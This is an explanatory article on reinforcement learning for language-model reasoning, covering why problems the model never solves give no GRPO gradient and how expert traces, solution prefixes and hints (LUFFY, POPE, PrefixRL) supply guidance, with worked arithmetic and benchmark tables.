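# Solution prefixes, hints and expert traces as guidance in reinforcement learning for language-model reasoning

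## Why a model learns nothing from problems it never solves

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards trains language models on problems whose answers a program can check, chiefly in mathematics and code. The model attempts each problem several times, the program marks each attempt right or wrong, and training makes the right attempts more probable and the wrong ones less so. The method needs final answers but no worked solutions. It also needs the model to succeed sometimes, and a small model may fail the hardest problems in a training set a hundred times in a row. From 2025 on, many researchers helped models with such problems during training by supplying a complete solution, the opening of one, or a hint. Most of their experiments used open models of about 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on competition mathematics, so the scores are weak evidence of what the strongest current systems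 can do.

### Policies, rollouts and rewards

A language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. Given the text so far, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software draws the next token from those probabilities. In reinforcement learning, such a rule for choosing the next action is called a policy. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), Liu, Chen and colleagues define the state as the question plus the tokens written so far, and the action as the next token. The policy is usually written $\pi_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

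A rollout is one complete attempt at a problem. The checker extracts the final answer, compares it with the known one, and returns a reward of 1 if they match and 0 if they do not. It ignores the reasoning, so a lucky guess also earns a 1. This seems to matter less than one might fear. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, read a base model's correct answers to 25 grade-school problems that it solved less than 5% of the time, and found at least one valid chain of reasoning for 24 of them.

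Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the simpler way to train on solutions. It takes a written solution and raises the probability of each token given the tokens before it, without using a reward or having the model attempt the problem. Such solutions are off-policy, meaning that they come from a person, another model, or the same model under a different prompt. Text is on-policy if the model being trained generated it under the same prompt. Standard reinforcement learning for reasoning uses only on-policy text, so it can reinforce only what the model already writes at least occasionally.

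How much a model varies its attempts therefore matters a good deal. Entropy measures how spread out its next-token probabilities are. It is near zero when one token has almost all the probability and high when many tokens share it. When entropy collapses during training, the model almost stops trying alternatives, so its attempts at a problem tend to all succeed or all fail.

The standard measure of what a model can reach by repeated trying is pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ independent attempts is correct. If the success rate on a problem is $p$, pass@k is $1-(1-p)^k$. Nobody knows $p$ exactly, and Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, showed that plugging an estimate of it into that formula gives a biased result. They instead draw $n \geq k$ attempts, count the $c$ correct ones, and compute

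$$1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k},$$

which is the share of all possible selections of $k$ attempts that contain at least one correct attempt. With two correct out of eight, the estimate is 0.25 for pass@1 and 0.79 for pass@4. With none correct it is zero for every $k$.

Yue and colleagues compared models before and after reinforcement learning on this measure. The trained models scored higher at $k=1$, but the base models overtook them once $k$ reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about 9% at $k=128$. These results suggest that training mostly made the models quicker to find solutions they could already reach, and that they lost some of the rarer ones.

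### From rewards to an update

Most of the guided methods modify Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Shao, Wang and colleagues introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). For a problem $q$, GRPO samples a group of $G$ rollouts $o_1,\dots,o_G$ and collects their rewards $R_1,\dots,R_G$. Each rollout then receives an advantage, which is its reward measured against the group:

$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\bar R}{\sigma_R}.$$

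Here $\bar R$ is the mean of the group's rewards and $\sigma_R$ is their standard deviation. Every token in the rollout shares the advantage $A_i$. An older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains a second network of comparable size to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO uses the group's mean reward instead, which saves the memory the second network would need.

Suppose that two of eight rollouts are correct. The mean reward is 0.25, and subtracting it from each reward gives 0.75 for a correct rollout and −0.25 for a wrong one. Dividing by the standard deviation, 0.433, then gives advantages of 1.73 and −0.58. Some versions skip this division and use 0.75 and −0.25 as the advantages. Liu, Chen and colleagues removed the division in their variant, Dr. GRPO, because dividing by a small standard deviation gives extra weight to problems that the model nearly always or nearly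 never solves.

The update then tries to increase the following objective, averaged over the problems in the batch:

$$J(\theta)=\operatorname*{mean}_{i}\ \operatorname*{mean}_{t}\ \min\Big(r_{i,t}A_i,\ \operatorname{clip}(r_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\Big),\qquad r_{i,t}=\frac{p^{\text{new}}_{i,t}}{p^{\text{old}}_{i,t}}.$$

The inner mean runs over the tokens $t$ of rollout $i$, and the outer mean over the $G$ rollouts. (Dr. GRPO also drops the inner mean's division by rollout length, because it reduces the penalty per token for long wrong answers.) Here $p^{\text{new}}_{i,t}$ is the probability that the current policy $\pi_\theta$ gives to token $t$ of rollout $i$, given the problem and all the earlier tokens, and $p^{\text{old}}_{i,t}$ is the same probability under the old weights, which generated the rollout. The ratio $r_{i,t}$ compares the two. It starts at 1, but trainers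 often take several steps on the same batch of rollouts, so the model drifts away from the version that generated them. The ratio corrects for that drift. It stays close to 1 because the two policies are nearly the same model, which is not the case when a different author wrote the text.

Clipping limits how far one batch can push a token's probability. With $\varepsilon=0.2$, the update stops rewarding a token in a successful rollout once its probability has risen by 20%, and stops penalizing a token in a failed rollout once its probability has fallen by 20%. The upper limit restricts unlikely tokens most. *DAPO* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a published recipe for large-scale training, points out that a token at probability 0.01 can rise only to 0.012, while a token at 0.9 has a nominal ceiling of 1.08, which has no effect because probabilities cannot exceed 1. In early runs, entropy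 collapsed and the attempts in some groups were nearly identical, so *DAPO* raised the upper limit to 1.28 times the old probability to leave unlikely tokens more room.

### The group in which every attempt fails

The gradient of $J$ is the direction in which a small change of the weights increases $J$ fastest, and training steps along it. If all eight rollouts fail, every reward is 0, so the mean $\bar R$ and every difference $R_i-\bar R$ are also 0. Versions that divide by the standard deviation would give 0/0, but training code usually adds a tiny constant to the denominator, so the advantage is 0 there too. With $A_i=0$, each term of the objective is $\min(r_{i,t}\cdot 0,\ \operatorname{clip}(\dots)\cdot 0)=0$, whatever the weights are. The objective for this problem is therefore constant and its gradient is zero, so adding more all-fail groups adds nothing to the total gradient.

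Punishing wrong answers does not change this. *DAPO* gives a wrong answer a reward of −1, but when every rollout in a group fails, the group mean is also −1, so the difference between each reward and the mean is still zero. The difference is also zero when every rollout is correct, though the model has less left to learn from those problems.

*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) shows that when $k$ of $G$ rollouts are correct, the first GRPO step on that problem equals $\sqrt{k(G-k)}/G$ times a direction that points from the wrong rollouts towards the correct ones. With eight rollouts, the factor is 0.5 when four are correct, 0.43 when two are correct, and 0 when none are.

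In some training set-ups, an unsolved problem still produces a small gradient from sources other than the reward. *DeepSeekMath* adds a penalty for moving away from a reference model (the KL term), and other recipes add an entropy bonus, but neither provides any information about how to solve the problem. Training on the other problems in the batch also changes the weights, and transfer from them can make an unsolved problem solvable, but its own failed attempts contribute nothing to that.

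A problem the model rarely solves is almost as little use for training as one it never solves, because a group of attempts helps only if it contains both right and wrong answers. If the attempts are independent, the probability of that is $1-p^G-(1-p)^G$, where $p$ is the success rate and $G$ is the number of attempts in the group.

| Success rate per attempt | Chance of a mixed group of 8 | Chance of a mixed group of 64 |
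|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 0.05 | 34% | 96% |
| 0.01 | 8% | 47% |
| 0.001 | 0.8% | 6% |
| 0 | 0% | 0% |

Larger groups help in the middle rows but require eight times as many attempts, and they make no difference in the last row. Bay and Yearick applied the formula to Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems with public success rates for Llama-3.1-8B over 64 attempts. They found that 44% of problems would give no signal with groups of eight, falling to 17% with groups of 64. These figures include problems that the model always gets right.

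*Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (Nie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports one run of Qwen3.5-9B with four answers per group, in which 54.75% of 800 groups were all-fail and 14.5% were all-correct. The problems came from GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems on which the starting model scored 25.5%. A 7-billion-parameter model had reached 88.2% on the same set in *DeepSeekMath* two years earlier, so some of the failures may have come from answer format or a length limit rather than wrong arithmetic.

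### Why more exploration is not enough

The advantage is zero because the group's own mean is subtracted from each reward, so one remedy is to subtract something else. Nie and colleagues gave every correct rollout an advantage of +1 and every wrong one −1, regardless of the group, so a group with no correct rollouts still pushes the model away from what it wrote. With groups of four, test accuracy after 200 steps was 73.8%, against 28.4% with the group mean. With groups of eight, the gap was smaller, at 85.8% against 81.7%.

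This remedy is weaker than those numbers suggest for problems that the model never solves. The push away from wrong answers does not single out the right one, and averaged over many samples it is proportional to the gradient of $p$, which is close to zero when $p$ is. *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* (2023) proves more generally that the expected gradient for an input is near zero whenever its rewards barely vary, including under PPO. The measurements of Nie and colleagues fit this result. Their method added 11.9 points to pass@1 but only 2.2 to pass@100, so it mostly made existing solutions easier to find.

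Yu, Zhang and colleagues instead discarded groups whose answers were all right or all wrong. Their method, dynamic sampling, keeps drawing problems until mixed groups fill the batch. The score on AIME 2024, a competition exam, rose from 42 to 50 when they added it as the last of their changes. The method uses computing time sensibly, but it leaves the hardest problems out of the update.

A model can fail to solve many of its training problems. In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-4B-Instruct 32 attempts at each of the roughly 17,000 problems in the *DAPO* training set, with a budget of 16,000 tokens, and it produced a correct rollout on fewer than half. They then took a set of problems that the model almost never solves, even in many attempts, and tried the obvious ways to make it explore more. Ordinary training, without these changes, eventually earned some reward on about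 6% of the set. An entropy bonus did no better, and entropy rose until the model failed to recover. A looser upper clipping limit also raised entropy without making noticeably more problems solvable. Rewarding the model for pass@$k$ instead of single attempts gave worse results as $k$ grew, which is unsurprising because that objective also needs at least one success.

Mixing in easier problems, in the hope that skills would carry over, sped up early gains on the hard set but led to a lower plateau than training on the hard problems alone. Qu and colleagues attribute this to interference, in which the updates keep improving performance on problems that already earn reward. These results come from one model and one collection of problems, but they agree with the algebra, which implies that the model can't learn from a problem until something produces a first success.

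### Three forms of guidance

Training can guide a model with an expert trace, a solution prefix, or a hint in the prompt. An expert trace is a full worked solution from a stronger model, a person, or one of the model's own rare successes. A solution prefix is the opening part of such a trace, and a hint is advice that is not the start of the answer. A simple problem that needs no guidance can illustrate the difference: "Find the sum of the whole numbers from 1 to 20."

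| Form | What the trainer supplies | What the model writes |
|---|---|---|
| Whole expert trace | "Pair numbers from the two ends: 1 + 20 = 21, 2 + 19 = 21, and so on. There are 10 pairs, so the sum is 10 × 21 = 210." This joins the group as a finished attempt. | Its other attempts, from the problem alone |
| Solution prefix | "Pair numbers from the two ends: 1 + 20 = 21, 2 + 19 = 21, and so on." | The rest: count the pairs and multiply |
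| Hint | "Look for pairs of numbers that have the same sum." | The whole solution, with the hint in view |

*Learning to Reason under Off-Policy Guidance* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses the whole trace. Its method, LUFFY, fills a group of eight with one solution from the stronger model DeepSeek-R1 and seven rollouts from the model being trained. Qu and colleagues use the prefix and an instruction to build on it. With a prefix or a hint, the model generates the text that earns the reward, but under a prompt it will not have at test time. By the definition above, that text is on-policy for the guided prompt and off-policy for the plain problem.

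## Deciding which problems need guidance and where to get it

Before supplying guidance, a trainer has to find out which problems the model cannot solve by itself. One training group in which every attempt fails is poor evidence that a problem is beyond the model. The table shows how often this happens for four success rates and four numbers of attempts.

| Success rate per attempt | 8 attempts | 32 attempts | 128 attempts | 512 attempts |
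|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 66% | 19% | 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1% | 92% | 72% | 28% | 0.6% |
| 0.5% | 96% | 85% | 53% | 8% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 97% | 88% | 60% |

### How many failures make a problem hard

Qu and colleagues called a problem hard if Qwen3-4B-Instruct failed it in all of 128 attempts, each with up to 32,000 tokens. They drew the candidates from the *DAPO* training set and two other collections, one of them the olympiad-level Omni-MATH. Setlur, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reuse your FLOPs*, set a stricter test for their method, PrefixRL. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B to write long chains of reasoning, then picked 1,000 problems that it failed in all of 512 attempts (a pass@512 of zero). At the usual 95% confidence level, 128 straight failures are compatible with a success rate of up to 2.3%, and 512 with a rate of up to about 0.6%.

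Neither test shows that a problem is out of reach. Setlur and colleagues kept sampling from the base model until they had a correct solution to every one of their 1,000 problems, so none had a success rate of zero. Qu and colleagues' hard set was even less out of reach. When they retested the untrained model on it, 0.57% of single attempts were correct, and pass@16 was 7.42%. A problem with a 0.57% success rate fails 128 attempts in a row about half the time, so we would expect many such problems in the hard set. If every problem in the set had that rate, pass@16 would be 8.7%. The measured value is close to this, which suggests that the successes came from many problems rather than a few easy ones.

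In these experiments, "hard" mostly means that one particular model has a success rate well under 1%. Setlur and colleagues chose problems based only on Llama's failures, though they also trained a Qwen model. A problem labeled hard may also become solvable after the model trains on other problems.

Testing all 17,000 *DAPO* problems with 128 attempts each would take about 2.2 million attempts. A trainer can avoid most of these by testing in stages, since one correct answer, barring a lucky guess, is enough to remove a problem from the list of those that may need guidance.

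### Attempts that run out of tokens

A token limit can make a problem look harder than it is. If the model reaches the limit before giving a final answer, the checker returns 0, just as it does for a wrong answer. With a limit of 16,000 tokens, the model would fail every attempt at a problem that needs 20,000, even if it could solve the problem reliably with a higher limit.

For this reason, Qu and colleagues let each test attempt run to its end, up to 32,000 tokens. They found that problems the model fails only because its attempts are cut off seldom cause trouble in training, because the model learns to shorten its reasoning. Such problems don't need ideas from an expert. The earlier finding that Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved fewer than half of the *DAPO* problems came from 32 attempts with a limit of 16,000 tokens each, so it probably overstates how many of them need guidance.

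Tang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Not Step Into the Same River Twice*, trained with a limit of only 8,192 tokens. When all eight attempts at a problem failed and all had been cut off at the limit, they asked the model to reason concisely and let it try eight more times. Their method also uses hints, but the request for brevity seems to have helped on its own. Removing it lowered the average score of Qwen3-8B-Base on six mathematics benchmarks from 49.0% to 47.2%.

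### Remedies that need no guidance

Guidance would be unnecessary if the model could be made to explore better, and the simplest way to try is to sample more attempts per problem. Tang and colleagues tested a version of GRPO that makes eight extra attempts, without a hint, whenever the first eight fail. Average pass@1 rose from 34.8% to 36.5% for Qwen3-4B-Base but fell from 44.0% to 41.7% for Qwen3-8B-Base. For the 4B model, the number of training groups in which every attempt failed stopped falling after about 150 steps, with or without the extra attempts. Setlur and colleagues increased attempts from 8 to 64 per problem on their harder set, but accuracy still improved only slowly relative to the computing time used.

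Qu and colleagues found that neither an entropy bonus nor a higher clipping limit raised the share of problems in their hard set with at least one correct answer in eight attempts of 16,000 tokens. They paired the entropy bonus with a penalty for moving away from the starting model.

The higher clipping limit raised entropy, although nothing in that objective rewards entropy. Qu and colleagues offer an explanation. On a hard problem, the rare correct rollout contains some tokens to which the model assigns low probability. A looser limit lets one update raise the probability of those tokens a good deal, but not enough for the model to reproduce the solution. The update mainly takes probability away from the tokens that were previously most likely. Some of the tokens that gain probability are words such as "Wait" and "maybe", which signal a change of direction and can be followed by many continuations.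 The next rollouts are then more random, and the effect builds up. The runs were very sensitive to the exact limit, so a milder setting might avoid the problem, though it would not supply a correct solution when the model finds none.

Training for pass@$k$ fails for a reason that a small example makes clear. The estimator that Qu and colleagues used gives a wrong rollout some credit if a random selection of $k$ rollouts that includes it would also contain a correct one. Suppose that one of eight rollouts is correct. Relative to the correct rollout, each wrong one receives a share of

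$$\frac{k-1}{7},$$

which is 0 for $k=1$, 0.43 for $k=4$ and 1 for $k=8$. At $k=8$ the correct rollout no longer stands out at all, and the update loses the one success the group had. The objective is useful for keeping a model from narrowing its answers on problems it already solves, which is a different task.

Better exploration can still help without guidance. In the comparison by Tang and colleagues, the full *DAPO* recipe, which includes the higher clipping limit and dynamic sampling, raised the average of Qwen3-4B-Base to 44.5%, almost ten points above GRPO, with no guidance. For the 8B model the gain was only 1.4 points. The scores come from benchmarks with many problems of moderate difficulty, and they don't show whether *DAPO* solved more of the hardest training problems.

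### Easier problems and ray interference

Qu and colleagues mixed 256 hard problems with the same number of easier ones. The easier problems had a starting success rate of about 30% in one run and about 60% in another, and the second run solved even fewer hard problems than the first. The team also measured the effect of using a larger number of easier problems, this time testing with up to 32,768 tokens. AIME 2025 and HMMT 2025 in the table are competition exams that were not part of the training, and HMMT is the harder of the two.

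| Training problems | Hard set, pass@1 | Hard set, pass@16 | AIME 2025, pass@1 | HMMT 2025, pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.6% | 7.4% | 48.1% | 29.1% |
| 256 hard | 13.6% | 32.9% | 49.6% | 31.0% |
| 256 hard, 256 easy | 8.2% | 23.8% | 57.2% | 37.2% |
| 256 hard, 1,000 easy | 2.2% | 25.1% | 61.9% | 37.0% |

Ordinary training on the hard problems alone worked better than one might expect, given that 128 attempts at each problem had failed. Its result also exceeded the 6% of problems that earned reward in the exploration tests. The longer token limit and the 16 attempts may explain part of that difference, but Qu and colleagues do not reconcile the two figures.

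Adding easy problems lowered the results on the hard set but raised them on both exams, so someone who mainly cares about exam scores would still add them. The results on the hard set may have dropped only because the model trained less on each hard problem. Unless the mixed runs were longer, each hard problem came up half as often with 256 easy problems added, and about a fifth as often with 1,000.

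Qu and colleagues instead blame ray interference, a term from a 2019 paper by Schaul and colleagues on why reinforcement learning stalls. The model uses the same weights for every problem. When it trains on an easy problem and a hard one, at first only the easy one produces a gradient, so it alone determines the updates. Those updates make successful rollouts on the easy problem more likely, which increases its influence on the next update. If the hard problem needs a different approach, the updates can make its rare correct solution even rarer.

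Their experiment with two problems tests this more directly. When the model trained on the hard problem alone, it earned no reward until one attempt happened to succeed, and then it learned quickly. They next added an easy problem that was as similar as possible to the hard one in one run and as different as possible in another, measured by the model's numerical representations of the texts. Both easy problems had about the same starting success rate. With the dissimilar one, success on the easy problem rose quickly while success on the hard problem stagnated, and the model took much longer to solve the hard problem than when it trained on that problem alone.

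The two easy problems presumably took up the same share of training, so neither difficulty nor lost practice explains why the dissimilar one did more damage. It is less clear whether a similar problem helps. Qu and colleagues write in their main text that it slightly sped up learning, but in the caption to the same experiment that learning took many more steps than with the hard problem alone. A single pair of problems can show that interference happens, but not how much of the drop in the table it explains.

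Setlur and colleagues found results consistent with this. All their training problems started with success rates under 10%, and after 200 steps of ordinary training, the rates had risen a lot for a small group of problems and barely changed for the rest. This support is not quite independent, because Setlur is an author of both papers, but the model and most of the set-up were different.

### Where guidance can come from

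Human solutions are a convenient source of guidance because they already exist for most problems in the common training sets and do not depend on any model having solved the problem. Their style makes them difficult to use, because people write solutions for readers and leave out the false starts and checks that fill a reasoning model's own text. Qu and colleagues could not get LUFFY, which puts whole solutions among the model's attempts, to train stably on human solutions. They had more success using the opening of a solution only as context.

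Solution quality also varies. Qu and colleagues reproduce a human solution from Omni-MATH to a problem about the smallest set of distinct numbers in which each number is a sum of $k$ others. The solution arrives at $k+4$ without writing down a set that works, and it dismisses smaller sets in one sentence. For a problem from *DAPO*, they show a solution by Gemini 2.5 Pro, so not all of their guidance was written by humans.

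A stronger model can write solutions in the long, exploratory style that reasoning models use. For LUFFY, Yan and colleagues started from about 94,000 problems in OpenR1-Math-220k, a public collection that already contained solutions by DeepSeek-R1. They removed solutions that were longer than 8,192 tokens or whose final answer failed an automated check. Tang and colleagues, who trained on the same set, counted 45,792 remaining problems.

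This filter probably removes the hardest problems, because it drops those that DeepSeek-R1 got wrong or needed a long time to solve. Yan and colleagues also did not select for problems that their own model failed. A gain from training on this set is therefore evidence about guidance on a broad mixture of problems, and only indirect evidence about guidance on problems the model never solves.

Downloading ready-made traces avoids the work of generating them. But a teacher model can't supply solutions to problems it fails, and Tang and colleagues object that a company training its best model may have no stronger model to use as a teacher.

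Using the model's own rare successes as guidance avoids that dependence. If the success rate is $p$, finding one correct solution takes $1/p$ attempts on average, so a problem with a 0.1% success rate needs about 1,000. Each search attempt takes less compute than a training rollout because it needs no weight update. Setlur and colleagues count two arithmetic operations per model parameter for each token generated and six for each token in an update. A training rollout requires both, for a total of eight, so 1,000 search attempts use about as much compute as 250 training rollouts of the same length. Logs from earlier training runs may also contain correct solutions, which can be reused without further search.

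At very low success rates, though, a correct answer may be a lucky guess. Yue and colleagues read rare successes on grade-school problems with success rates under 5% and found valid reasoning behind nearly all of them. That may not hold for a single correct answer among thousands of attempts at an olympiad problem, and the reward alone can't show whether the reasoning was valid.

Setlur's group also compared a model's own solutions with another model's, using only the openings as guidance. For Llama-3.1-8B, openings from Qwen3-4B worked about as well as its own and took less computing time to collect, because Qwen needed fewer attempts to find a correct solution, whereas Llama's solutions helped Qwen less and took more computing time to collect. Setlur and colleagues think that a weaker model's solutions less often contain the step that reveals a good strategy. These results suggest that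 the source model's ability matters more than a close match in style, at least when the model being trained does not have to imitate the text.

Failed attempts are the only source of guidance that is always available. When every attempt in a group fails, Tang and colleagues list the wrong final answers in the prompt as answers to avoid. This required no outside solutions and added one to two days to training runs of five and seven days. But wrong answers give the model little information. If the listed answers would otherwise make up 90% of the model's answers, and the model avoided them perfectly, a success rate of 0.1% would rise to 1%, and a rate of zero would stay at zero. The list also has to be short, so the method suits numerical answers better than programs or proofs.

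Starting a learner partway through a known solution is an old idea in reinforcement learning. In *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration*, Salimans and Chen (2018) trained an agent on a video game in which reward is very hard to find by chance. They started it from late points in a recorded successful game and moved the starting point earlier as it improved. In 2024, Xi and colleagues applied the same reverse curriculum to language models in R3, which starts from late points in worked solutions and moves back towards the problem alone. R3 is mainly of historical interest because it predates the current practice of training models to write long chains of reasoning.

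### Choosing a source

The choice depends mostly on why the attempts fail and on what solutions already exist.

| Situation | What to try first | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Most attempts hit the token limit | A longer limit or a request for brevity, before any guidance | Longer attempts cost more |
| The data set includes human solutions | A short opening as a prefix, or a hint based on the solution | Gaps in the argument, and a style that is hard to imitate |
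| A stronger model solves the problem | Its long solution, whole or in part | No help on problems the stronger model fails |
| No stronger model exists, but the model succeeds about once in 1,000 attempts | The model's own correct solutions, starting with old logs | The cost of the search, and lucky guesses |
| Only short final answers are available, and there is no budget for a long search | Wrong answers from failed attempts, as a hint | Too little information for the hardest problems |
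| Thousands of attempts fail and nobody has a solution | Leaving the problem out for now and testing it again later | The model may never get to learn from it |

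## Adding a complete expert solution to the model's own attempts

When a data set contains full solutions by a stronger model, the most direct remedy for an all-fail group is to place one of them in the group as if the model being trained had written it. The solution earns a reward of 1, so the rewards differ and the advantages are no longer zero. LUFFY (Yan et al., NeurIPS 2025) uses a procedure called mixed-policy GRPO to do this for every problem, including those the model can already solve.

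### One group, step by step

The checker grades the model's seven rollouts and the stored DeepSeek-R1 solution the same way. The stored solution always passes because Yan and colleagues kept only correct ones.

The trainer then takes one mean over the eight rewards and subtracts it from each. LUFFY follows Dr. GRPO in not dividing by the standard deviation. If $s$ of the model's seven attempts succeed, the group holds $s+1$ correct solutions, and the advantages are

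$$A_{\text{correct}}=1-\frac{s+1}{8}=\frac{7-s}{8},\qquad A_{\text{wrong}}=-\frac{s+1}{8}.$$

| Own successes out of 7 | Each correct solution, including the expert trace | Each wrong attempt | Expert trace's share of the positive total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.875 | −0.125 | 100% |
| 1 | 0.75 | −0.25 | 50% |
| 3 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 25% |
| 5 | 0.25 | −0.75 | 17% |
| 7 | 0 | none | none |

One update uses all eight solutions. The model's own rollouts contribute as in ordinary GRPO. Each token of the expert trace contributes with the trace's advantage and a weight, explained in the next section, that depends on the probability the model assigns to that token. The update therefore makes the trace more probable and the wrong attempts less probable. Supervised fine-tuning would push the model equally hard towards the trace whether or not it could solve the problem, and would not push it away from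 any solution.

The trace also changes the advantages of the model's own attempts, because its guaranteed success raises the group's mean reward. If one of the seven attempts succeeds, adding the trace lowers that attempt's advantage from 0.86 to 0.75 and each failure's from −0.14 to −0.25. If all seven succeed, every advantage is zero, so the group provides no learning signal, as in ordinary GRPO.

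### Does imitation fade by itself?

Yan and colleagues argue that this scoring automatically balances imitation and exploration. The model imitates the expert while its own attempts fail, then favors its own attempts once they start to succeed.

The arithmetic partly supports this. As the model goes from no successes to five, the trace's advantage falls from 0.875 to 0.25, and its share of the total positive advantage falls from 100% to one sixth. But a correct rollout by the model never gets a larger advantage than the trace, so the model's own solutions outweigh the trace only by outnumbering it. Length also matters because LUFFY drops GRPO's division by rollout length. Before any weighting, a 6,000-token trace has three times as many terms in the objective as a 2,000-token rollout.

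The fading also depends on the model's success on each problem, not on how long training has run. If the model never solves a problem, the trace has an advantage of 0.875 every time that problem comes up. The model most needs help on these problems, but training keeps pushing it towards one fixed text.

In LUFFY's main run, imitation had little time to fade on any single problem. The run took 500 steps with 128 problems each, which makes 64,000 groups for about 45,000 problems, or 1.4 visits per problem on average. Most of the fading must therefore have come from the model getting better at problems in general.

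The training curves fit that account. At first, LUFFY's rollouts grew longer, towards the length of DeepSeek-R1's solutions, and its training reward dipped. Later the reward rose above that of ordinary reinforcement learning. The pressure to imitate may decline during training, but the finished model still writes a good deal like DeepSeek-R1. Yan and colleagues compared the trained models' solutions to 1,000 held-out problems with DeepSeek-R1's using BLEU, which scores overlapping runs of words from 0 to 100. The solutions scored 8.8 after ordinary reinforcement learning, 44.8 after LUFFY and 57.5 after supervised fine-tuning.

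### What LUFFY gained

In the main experiment, Yan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model already specialized in mathematics, on the filtered DeepSeek-R1 traces. They extended its original context window of 4,096 tokens to fit the longer traces. The comparison run used the same problems and eight of the model's own rollouts.

| Benchmark | Starting model | Ordinary reinforcement learning | LUFFY |
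|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 11.5 | 25.1 | 29.4 |
| AIME 2025 | 4.9 | 15.3 | 23.1 |
| AMC | 31.3 | 62.0 | 65.6 |
| MATH-500 | 43.6 | 84.4 | 87.6 |
| Minerva | 7.4 | 39.3 | 37.5 |
| OlympiadBench | 15.6 | 46.8 | 57.2 |
| Average of the six | 19.0 | 45.5 | 50.1 |
| Average of three general benchmarks | 15.4 | 57.3 | 57.8 |

The 4.6-point gain in mathematics comes largely from OlympiadBench and AIME 2025. On the general benchmarks, which cover science and other academic subjects, the gain is only half a point. Yan and colleagues mark this gain as statistically significant, but their test resamples benchmark questions and does not account for variation between training runs. Another LUFFY run reached 61.8 on these benchmarks, but it trained for 860 steps instead of the ordinary run's 500.

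The abstract gives larger gains for LUFFY, of 6.4 points in mathematics and 6.2 outside it, but these are measured against the best earlier published models. Other teams had trained those models on other data, so the comparison in the table is a better guide to what the expert traces added. Yan and colleagues also reported higher mathematics scores than with supervised fine-tuning, but the fine-tuning baselines have since needed correction, which a later section covers.

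Adding the trace to the group did not produce the gain by itself. Mixed-policy GRPO with a plain importance weight averaged 44.4, about a point below ordinary reinforcement learning. It improved quickly at first and then stalled, and its entropy collapsed faster than in ordinary training. Policy shaping, which gives more weight to unlikely expert tokens, raised the average to 47.8.

The last 2.3 points came from no longer clipping the model's own tokens. Yan and colleagues found that the clipping limits applied more often when the groups included expert traces, and suspected that this held back learning. Without the traces, either change made ordinary reinforcement learning worse, lowering its score to 42.0 with the shaping function and to 44.9 without clipping.

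LUFFY also beat ordinary training on other models, by 8.0 points on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and by 5.5 on the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. On Llama-3.1-8B it averaged 13.2, compared with 9.6 for ordinary training and 17.1 for Meta's instruction-tuned version. Most of the 3.6-point gain over ordinary training came from MATH-500, the easiest of the six benchmarks for these models, and both AIME scores stayed below 2%.

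### A rising reward on hard problems

The paper's strongest claim is that LUFFY trains weak models where ordinary reinforcement learning fails. Yan and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on two subsets of the data. The easy one had 7,300 problems that DeepSeek-R1 solved within 2,000 tokens, and the hard one had 25,400 that it solved within 4,000. Ordinary reinforcement learning worked on the easy subset, but its reward collapsed to zero on the hard one. LUFFY's reward rose steadily on both.

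This is real evidence that the traces kept training alive. The model wrote its rollouts from the plain problem, with no prefix or hint to lean on, so a sustained rise in their success rate means that it was solving more training problems unaided. (If the plotted average counts the expert trace, it would start at 0.125 even with no success by the model, and only the rise above that level would count.)

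The result is much weaker evidence that LUFFY taught the model to solve problems it could never solve before. "Hard" refers to the length of DeepSeek-R1's solution, and nobody checked which problems Llama failed in a large number of attempts. The hard subset also appears to include the easy one, which would make up about 29% of it, and the rising reward could come mainly from those easy problems. The overlap also makes the collapse of ordinary training puzzling, since Llama had learned from the same problems in the run on the easy subset. Some instability may have contributed to the collapse, in addition to a lack of correct answers.

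In a 500-step run, the model would see each problem in the hard subset about two and a half times, so it could also have memorized some answers from the traces. A test on new problems would settle whether it had, but Yan and colleagues show only training reward for the hard subset, and Llama's benchmark scores come from training on the easy subset.

### Inserting the trace only when every attempt fails

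LUFFY includes a trace even when the model doesn't need one. An obvious variation is to add one only when every attempt has failed. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *From Off-Policy to On-Policy* on agents that operate a computer from screenshots. They trained UI-TARS-1.5-7B on 128 tasks from OSWorld-Verified, a benchmark of everyday desktop work, with groups of eight attempts. The expert was Agent S2, which divides planning and execution among several components. Because of this, the researchers first had to convert its records into actions the smaller model could take.

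| Training | Success on training tasks | Success on held-out tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 55.1% | 5.7% |
| Ordinary GRPO | 58.0% | 5.3% |
| LUFFY, with a trace in every group | 65.4% | 2.2% |
| A trace only when all attempts fail | 66.5% | 1.3% |
| BEPA | 73.2% | 10.3% |

Waiting for a complete failure made little difference. The arithmetic above suggests why: LUFFY already concentrates its push towards the trace on groups where the model fails, so a strict rule removes mostly weak pushes. (The two runs also weighted expert tokens differently, so this is not a clean test of timing.)

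Both kinds of insertion raised success on the training tasks but lowered it on the held-out tasks, a drop that a training reward curve can't reveal. However, the held-out numbers are small. The 241 held-out tasks included 211 that neither Agent S2 nor the starting model had solved, and 2.2% of the 241 is about five tasks, while 5.3% is about thirteen.

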